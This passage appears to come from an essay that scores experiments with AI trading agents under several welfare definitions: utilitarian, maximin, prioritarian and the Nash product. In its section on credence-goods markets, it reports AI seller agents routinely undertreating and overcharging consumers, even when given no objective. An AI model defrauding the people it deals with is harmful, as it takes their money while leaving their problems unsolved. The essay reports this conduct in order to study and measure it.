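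These players knew whether they were rich or poor when they voted. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested how people choose when they don't know their position. In five online studies with about 2,500 participants, each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal quality. The other three members were computer programs, though most participants thought they were human. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant either before or after learning which field they had. The assistant could help the most disadvantaged members, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Weidinger and colleagues call the principle of helping the most disadvantaged "prioritarian", but we call it maximin because it aims to maximise the lowest harvest.

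In the first four studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high among people who didn't know their field as among those who did. In the second study, some participants later moved to a position where their original principle would cost them money. Of those who had chosen to help the worst-off without knowing their field, 66% kept that principle, compared with 29% of those who had chosen the largest harvest.

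Attitudes to risk explained little of this, which counts against the idea that people pick maximin out of caution. Whether participants mentioned fairness predicted their choices much better, although they gave these explanations after choosing and may partly have been justifying themselves. In the fifth study, the researchers showed only charts of the results, labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no clear effect. Many people may therefore have been responding more to the description of helping the disadvantaged than to the numbers.

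People chose differently in an older experiment that offered more options. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students discuss four principles for distributing income without knowing what their own income would be. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, report that 23 groups agreed to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum. One chose to maximise the lowest income (maximin), one to maximise the average without a guarantee, and two to maximise it with a limit on inequality. Seven couldn't agree. Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer a guaranteed minimum, so their result shows that many people prefer maximin to the highest total, but not that they prefer it to every alternative.

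### What AI models choose

A platform might instead ask an AI model to divide its resources. Deck and colleagues repeated the students' experiment with groups of AI agents, and 29 of 33 groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. But the results varied with the model and the language. Of the groups using Chinese models, 14 of 33 chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 using American models. With personas written in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English.

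Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign tasks to 12 smaller AI models. Each model's overall score was its productivity, measured as correct answers per unit of cost, multiplied by 1 minus the Gini index of how many tasks each recipient got. The researchers conclude that most models have a strong "utilitarian" preference, meaning that they favour productivity over equality. A simpler explanation is that most of the models were poor at both goals, partly because some trusted the recipients' initial ratings over their actual results. No model scored above 70 for productivity, while a rule that kept choosing from the recipients with the best records scored 122. Random assignment got a better overall score than 15 of the 20 models.

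A model's choice can also depend on how the question is put. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide goods between people who valued them differently. The models rarely proposed the most equal division, which people often favour. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose from a list of divisions, they consistently preferred equal ones. Neither format is enough to show that a model holds a settled view of welfare.

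In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put models in the position of a recipient, asking them questions that 150 people had answered about whether a share of pirate treasure was acceptable or whether to swap it for someone else's. The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time, with the most recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, at 61%. The models were stricter than people about shares when someone else's was worth more to them. They also almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, which some people did. An agent like this could misrepresent a generous principal by refusing a concession the principal would gladly make.

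### Adding users' views to the formula

Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose asking each user how much they dislike inequality and putting the answers into the objective. In their main example, the platform replaces each person's utility uᵢ with:

vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (average shortfall) − βᵢ × (average lead)

A person's average shortfall is the total amount by which they are behind everyone who is better off, divided by the number of other people. Their average lead is the total amount by which they are ahead of everyone who is worse off, divided by the same number. The parameters αᵢ and βᵢ, both below one half, measure how much the person minds each kind of inequality. The platform maximises the sum of the vᵢ.

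Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen all have an α of 0.2 and a β of 0.1. Schedule A now scores 139.2, B scores 140.6 and C scores 120, so B replaces A as the highest-scoring schedule. If all three users have the same α and β, B scores highest once α + β is more than about 0.28. C can never score highest, because α + β would have to be more than 1.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss in ordinary total welfare grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, however many people there are. The gain, measured by the new objective, can be far larger than this loss. But the largest loss to one person can grow with the size of the group, so a small loss in total welfare may come with a very large loss for someone.

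The method also gives people a new reason to exaggerate. If Ana and Ben don't mind inequality at all, Chen's agent can still get B chosen by reporting an α of 0.4, whether or not Chen cares about inequality. The method also counts preferences about what other people have, which Dworkin wanted to exclude. And the designer still makes the most important choice, which is to add everything up. A user who thinks the worst-off should always come first can only report a large number, which the platform weighs against everyone else's.

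### What a majority can justify

Majority support for a welfare function does not show that it is the right one. In our example, Ana and Ben would outvote Chen and choose A because it benefits them, which gives Chen no reason to think A is fair. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce a "tyranny of the majority". They consider the danger smaller in their game, where the poor outnumber the rich, and suggest adding protections for minorities similar to those that exist in law.

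Votes cast before people know their position are better evidence of what is fair, because self-interest can't explain them. But a majority can still be wrong. Deck and colleagues warn against inferring what ought to happen from what people believe, and Weidinger and colleagues accept that their experiments can't settle the moral question.

The platform has to use some function even though its users disagree, and a fair vote can at least give the losers a reason to accept a rule they think mistaken. That reason is strong when different people lose on different occasions, but weak when Chen loses every time. Its strength also depends on who may vote. If only users can vote, Dara has no say about the noise, and if each agent has a vote, Ana can get more votes by buying more agents.

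A platform should therefore let everyone it seriously affects vote once, on a general rule, before they know where they will be in the schedule. It should also guarantee a minimum that later majorities can't remove. A minimum of 30 rules out schedule A, because Chen would fall below it, and schedule C, because Dara would, leaving only B. The level of the minimum then decides the outcome, which is a good reason to vote on that level too.

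## What experiments with AI agents in markets show under each definition

Since late 2025, researchers have let AI agents trade with each other in office markets, simulated restaurants and auctions. Some teams measured success by prices, some by consumers' gains and some by total income. Their figures are often detailed enough to rescore the results with a different welfare function, which sometimes changes which outcome ranks first.

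### Better prices for people with better agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each person had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them individually for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

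The researchers ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and after its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, people met to exchange the goods.

The stronger model, Opus, got better prices than Haiku. On average, for the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A Haiku agent sold a broken bicycle for $38, while in another copy of the market an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

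Total surplus is the same at $38 and $65, because the $27 that the buyer loses at the higher price goes to the seller. A utilitarian would ask whether a dollar matters more to the buyer or the seller, and an egalitarian or prioritarian would ask which of them is worse off. The Nash product multiplies the amounts that each gains over having no deal. Suppose the seller would have accepted anything above $20. The buyer's agent had advertised a budget of up to $100 "for the right ride". If the buyer would have paid $100 for this bicycle, the product is higher at $65 (1,575) than at $38 (1,116). If the buyer's limit was $70, the product is higher at $38 (576) than at $65 (225).

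Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The extra deals might have increased total surplus, since a missed deal can leave both sides worse off. But an item can only be sold once, so the Opus agents may have taken some deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. To tell whether total surplus rose, we would need to compare it between the all-Opus and mixed markets. Anthropic asked people for their prices in interviews, which gives a rough basis for this comparison, although an asking price is usually higher than the least a seller would accept.

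Chance decided who had the weaker model, so everyone in the mixed markets had the same prospects. Outside the experiment, people will probably pay for better agents, and differences in the prices agents negotiate would then tend to move money from poorer people to richer people. Utilitarians who think a dollar matters more to the poor would count that as a loss, and prioritarians would count it as a larger loss.

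People in the experiment gave deals made by Opus and Haiku almost the same average fairness score, 4.05 and 4.06. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), so opposite complaints cancel out, and an average near 4 doesn't prove that individual deals seemed fair. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off.

Answers to another survey question suggest a different explanation. Participants saw and ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The participants could compare the two results, so they weren't simply unaware of what they had missed. Perhaps they cared more about which items they bought and sold than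 about a few dollars.

The evidence that Haiku made people worse off is therefore strong if we measure welfare in money, but weak if we measure it by their informed preferences. The evidence is also partly hypothetical, because nobody carried out the deals in the mixed markets.

### When the first offer decides the price

An agent can also get a better price because it speaks first. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in three kinds of market and varied what each agent knew about the other side. In their bargaining game, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent take turns to propose a price. The researchers score the result with a version of the Nash product:

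W = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

Here v is what the item is worth to the buyer, c is the seller's cost and p is the price. An equal split of the gains scores 1, and no deal scores 0.

Agents with "coarse" information knew only whether some price would benefit both sides, while agents with "full" information knew both v and c. When two copies of Grok 4.7 bargained for up to six messages, full information raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 80% to 100%. But the average score of the deals fell from 0.89 (a split of about 67 to 33) to 0.17 (about 96 to 4).

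Someone who judges outcomes by surplus would prefer full information here, because more of the worthwhile deals went through. But full information did much worse on the Nash product, where the average score, including failed negotiations, fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

Most of the gains went to whichever agent made the first offer. Sellers received 98.7% of the gains when they started and 17.4% when they didn't. If the same people bargain often and are equally likely to start, each can expect about half of the gains over time, and they make more deals under full information. An egalitarian who compares people's expected gains over time could therefore accept these lopsided deals, while one who compares the gains from each deal would reject them. Both would object if a platform always let sellers start.

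At six messages, full information raised the overall score for seven of the ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, whose score rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

### Trades that fail

Agents that compete over a price can lose the trade. In the auctions that Erdogan and colleagues simulated, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time. The market pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. The pairs trade in that order, each at the midpoint of its two prices, until the market reaches a pair whose bid is below the asking price.

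With coarse information, the agents knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, and with full information they knew the exact amounts. The table shows the share of the highest possible surplus that five of the models each achieved.

| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
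| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full information lowered the surplus for nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash. The market still paired the right people, and would have achieved over 99% of the possible surplus if every worthwhile pair had traded. But sellers who knew what buyers could afford asked for more, and most buyers' agents bid less. Suppose an item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 20. If the buyer bids 45 and the seller asks for 55, the gap of 10 prevents the trade, and they lose a surplus of 60.

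That failure is bad by any definition that respects Pareto improvements, since a sale at 50 would have made both better off. But coarse information may still be worse for some traders, because some of those who still trade under full information may get better prices. In a smaller test with four models, the sellers' share of the gains rose when only sellers had exact information and fell when only buyers did.

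Maximin and the Nash product are often uninformative when applied to the traders' gains. In 20 of the 30 simulated markets, the outcome with the highest surplus leaves at least one buyer and one seller without a trade, so the lowest gain and the product of everyone's gains are both zero. An egalitarian would have to consider the traders' whole situations instead.

The third game shows a similar problem with reported changes. Two agents swap units of resources that their principals value differently. Exact information helps an agent find a swap that is better for its own principal but worse in total. When both agents used GPT-6 Sol, in markets where the second agent had more scope to do this, full information raised the second principal's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total but lowered the first principal's by 22.5 points.

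The total therefore fell by 11.4 points. A utilitarian would count this as a loss if the gains measure welfare. An egalitarian or prioritarian would need to know which side was worse off to begin with, because a large enough difference between the two sides' circumstances could justify the change. With Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, full information raised the average gains of both sides, so this question does not arise.

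### Counting only consumers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated consumers send agents to find a restaurant or a contractor. Each consumer wants particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating, and the researchers calculate the consumer's utility as follows:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The value is twice the average price of the items the consumer wants. If that average is $10, a meal that meets every requirement gives the consumer a utility of 12 if it costs $8 and a utility of 8 if it costs $12.

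The researchers measure welfare by adding up the consumers' utilities, so the higher price reduces it by 4. Total surplus stays the same because the restaurant receives the extra $4. If the consumer instead buys an $8 meal without the outdoor seating, their utility is −8, and the $20 of value that a suitable meal would have created is lost. The sum of consumers' utilities combines overpayment and bad matches in one figure, although only the bad matches necessarily waste anything.

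When given the three businesses that best matched each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for consumers. But when agents had to search for themselves, going from 3 search results to 100 lowered consumers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

A fall of 44% could mean that every consumer got 44% less, or that 44 in every 100 got nothing and the rest lost nothing. The sum is the same in both cases, but maximin and prioritarian functions would rank the second case lower if the consumers started out equally well off. The sum also gives more weight to people with expensive orders, so a consumer who wants $40 of food counts four times as much as one who wants $10.

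The agents also accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Consumers lose from this only when a later offer would have been better, but a slower business loses the sale even if its offer was just as good. A measure that counts only consumers leaves out this loss. An egalitarian would want to know who owns the slower businesses, since a family restaurant may be less able than a chain to pay for a fast agent.

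These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But the problem with the measure would remain, because better agents would still have to divide the gains between consumers and businesses.

### What agents know about their principals

All the simulated agents knew exactly what their principals valued, but agents that represent real people have to find out, and they make mistakes. In the office market, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. If we calculated surplus from the most he had said he would pay, the purchase could look like a gain.

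Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this problem in a market without money. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared that ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

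That accuracy is impressive after a five-minute chat, but it makes for unreliable trades. Suppose two agents swap books because each thinks its principal will prefer the other book, and each has a 61% chance of being right. Both people gain only 37% of the time, and both lose 15% of the time. In the other 48% of cases, one gains and the other loses. A trade that both agents expect to be a Pareto improvement is therefore often not one for the people they represent, though agents probably do better on the trades they are most confident about.

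Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because information about participants was missing, and that the agents traded well given what they knew. When the researchers reran each market dozens of times with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. In the earlier office market, too, people who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't get significantly better prices after the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices.

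Rankings of books avoid willingness to pay's bias towards richer people, but they don't measure how much anyone gains. Suppose one set of trades gives three people their first, first and sixth choices, and another gives each of them their third choice. The first set is better if we add up the ranks, since its total is 8 rather than 9 and lower is better, but the second is better under maximin. Both calculations assume that a third choice is equally good for everyone. Adding also assumes that each step down the list is an equal loss, but someone who would enjoy nine of the ten books loses very little by getting their sixth choice.

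A prioritarian needs still more information, because rank alone can't show whose life is going badly. That information hardly matters when the agents are exchanging free summer books, and maximizing total enjoyment would be reasonable there. It would matter if they were exchanging hospital appointments or school places.

### Giving sellers a welfare aim

So far, the agents have mostly tried to do well for their own principals. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) gave some sellers' agents a different aim. It simulated markets for credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatment, where the seller knows what the buyer needs but the buyer can't easily check. Every agent used GPT-5.1.

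In each market, four sellers compete for four consumers. Each consumer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and solving either is worth 10. A major treatment costs the seller 6 and solves both kinds of problem, while a minor treatment costs 2 and solves only small ones. Each seller posts a price for each treatment, and a consumer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

Honest treatment creates a surplus of 4 for a big problem and 8 for a small one, so a round with four consumers can produce an average total surplus of 24. Sellers can cheat in three ways. Giving a minor treatment for a big problem turns a surplus of 4 into a loss of 2. Giving a major treatment for a small problem reduces the surplus from 8 to 4. Charging for a major treatment but providing a minor one moves money from the consumer to the seller without changing the total surplus.

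Erlei and Meub told some sellers that their only objective was to maximise their own payoff. They told others, "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B" (the consumer). They told a third group to maximise the total payoff of the seller and the consumer, and gave a fourth group no objective. In each market, all four sellers had the same instruction.

The table shows average results from markets that lasted 16 rounds, in which consumers could neither recognise sellers from earlier rounds nor check which treatment they had received. The last row comes from a 2011 experiment with human players. (Human sellers received 1.6 when they attracted nobody, which raises their average income.)

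| Sellers' objective | Income per seller | Income per consumer | Market total | Big problems undertreated | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04 | 1.61 | 14.6 | 100% | 62% |
| Own payoff | 1.31 | 2.50 | 15.2 | 100% | 99% |
| Fairness | −0.01 | 5.55 | **22.2** | 2% | 4% |
| Total payoff | −0.82 | 6.23 | 21.7 | 6% | 7% |
| Human players | 2.36 | 1.21 | 14.3 | 73% | 79% |

Giving agents either welfare aim nearly eliminated fraud and raised the total by more than 40%. When GPT-5.1 was given no objective, it cheated on big problems as consistently as when it was told to be selfish.

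The total of 15.2 for selfish sellers is suspiciously high, because four consumers should add no more than 12 per round. Each consumer these sellers treat should add only 3 on average, since half should have big problems that the treatment fails to solve. Small problems must have come up more often than the design intended. With equal numbers of big and small problems, the same behaviour would have produced a total of about 10, so the real benefit of the welfare aims is probably larger than it appears in the table. Small differences between the other rows may also be due to chance.

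Consumers received all of the benefit. Sellers who cared about fairness earned almost nothing, while consumers earned 5.55, a much larger gap than with selfish sellers. Competition is probably the reason, because the consumers' agents chose mainly by price and usually one seller served most of them. In one-round markets, fair-minded sellers whose treatments consumers could check asked about 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. Those prices would have split the gains equally if sellers treated consumers honestly, but no consumer accepted them.

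To apply maximin properly, we would need each person's income over all 16 rounds. It would be a mistake to use the averages in the table instead. We would then choose the sellers with no objective, because the lower of their two averages (1.61) is higher than the lower average for any other sellers. But under those sellers, a consumer with a big problem typically pays between 4 and 5 and gets nothing useful in return. The average combines these people with luckier consumers whose problems were small.

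The results change when consumers can check which treatment they received, so that sellers can't overcharge. The next table treats income as welfare and uses group averages, so it is only a rough guide. The last column multiplies the average seller's gain over a fallback of 0 by the average consumer's gain over a fallback of 1.6.

| Sellers' objective | Income per seller | Income per consumer | Market total | Lower average | Product of gains |
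|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 1.33 | 8.0 | 0.69 | Consumers below fallback |
| Own payoff | 0.54 | 1.93 | 9.9 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Fairness | 0.85 | 4.04 | 19.6 | **0.85** | **2.08** |
| Total payoff | 0.31 | 5.56 | **23.5** | 0.31 | 1.21 |

Here the best instruction depends on the definition of collective welfare. A utilitarian would tell sellers to maximise the total, while someone using maximin or the Nash product would tell them to be fair. A prioritarian would tell them to maximise the total if γ is below about 0.47 and to be fair if it is higher.

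The fair sellers also earned more than the selfish ones (0.85 against 0.54), so their principals might choose the fair instruction without being forced to. Sellers who maximised the total earned less than selfish ones, and in the first table they lost money, which a real business couldn't do for long. But because all the sellers in a market had the same objective, we can't tell from the experiment whether one fair seller could survive among three selfish ones.

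The fairness instruction also caused some waste, because fair sellers often gave major treatments for small problems. Erlei and Meub interpret this as an attempt to narrow the gap in payoffs. At prices of 6 and 8, however, an honest minor treatment gives the seller and the consumer 4 each, while an unnecessary major treatment gives them 2 each. This is a case of levelling down, since both end up worse off and their payoffs were already equal.

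A legal rule can bring some of the same benefits without changing the sellers' aims. In one-round markets where a rule required sellers to solve the consumer's problem, every consumer took part, whatever the sellers' objective. Selfish sellers still overcharged, but that only moved money from consumers to sellers.

A platform could also give the welfare aim to a mediator and let each agent stay loyal to its principal. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models in the resource-swapping game. The mediator proposed the trade it thought would produce the highest total gain, and both agents had to accept it. When the mediator knew everyone's exact values, the total gain came close to the maximum. When it knew less, the agents did better by negotiating directly.

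This design is promising because the mediator can use exact values to find a good trade without giving either side an advantage in bargaining. A platform that preferred the Nash product could set the mediator to maximise that instead. However, the researchers gave the mediator true values. In a real market it would have to rely on the agents' reports, which may be exaggerated for the reasons given earlier.

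### The data that all three definitions need

As in the pricing experiment, each definition requires different facts:

| Definition | What a study has to report for each person |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Gain or loss in welfare, in units that are comparable between people |
| Egalitarian | Level of welfare under each outcome, on a shared scale |
| Prioritarian | Level of welfare under each outcome, on a shared scale with a meaningful zero |

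Researchers can calculate a person's gain in dollars if they know the price and the most that person would have paid, or the least they would have accepted. They then need evidence of what a dollar is worth to that person. They could start with the person's income and any special needs that the market affects, such as a disability.

The data should include people who made no deal, because they may be the worst off. They should also link each person's trades, so that we can tell whether losses even out over time or keep falling on the same people. To study unequal agents, we also need to know which model represented each person. When Erdogan and colleagues paired different models, they averaged the results over both ways of assigning the roles. This is a sensible way to test whether full information helps a pair of models overall, but the averages don't show which model's principal did better.

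Erdogan and colleagues have released their code and data, and *Magentic Marketplace* is open source, so other researchers can calculate the gains for each simulated person. But these people have no lives outside the market, so nobody can say which of them is worst off. Researchers could give them incomes drawn from a real population and assign weaker models to the poorer ones. They could also add people like Dara, who are affected by the trades but don't take part.

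Researchers who run experiments with real people need to ask only a few extra questions to calculate these scores. In the office market, the interviewer could have asked for the lowest price each seller would accept, the highest price each buyer would pay and a rough income band. Publishing these answers from 69 colleagues would invade their privacy, but the researchers could publish just the scores for several values of γ, along with the level of welfare they counted as zero.
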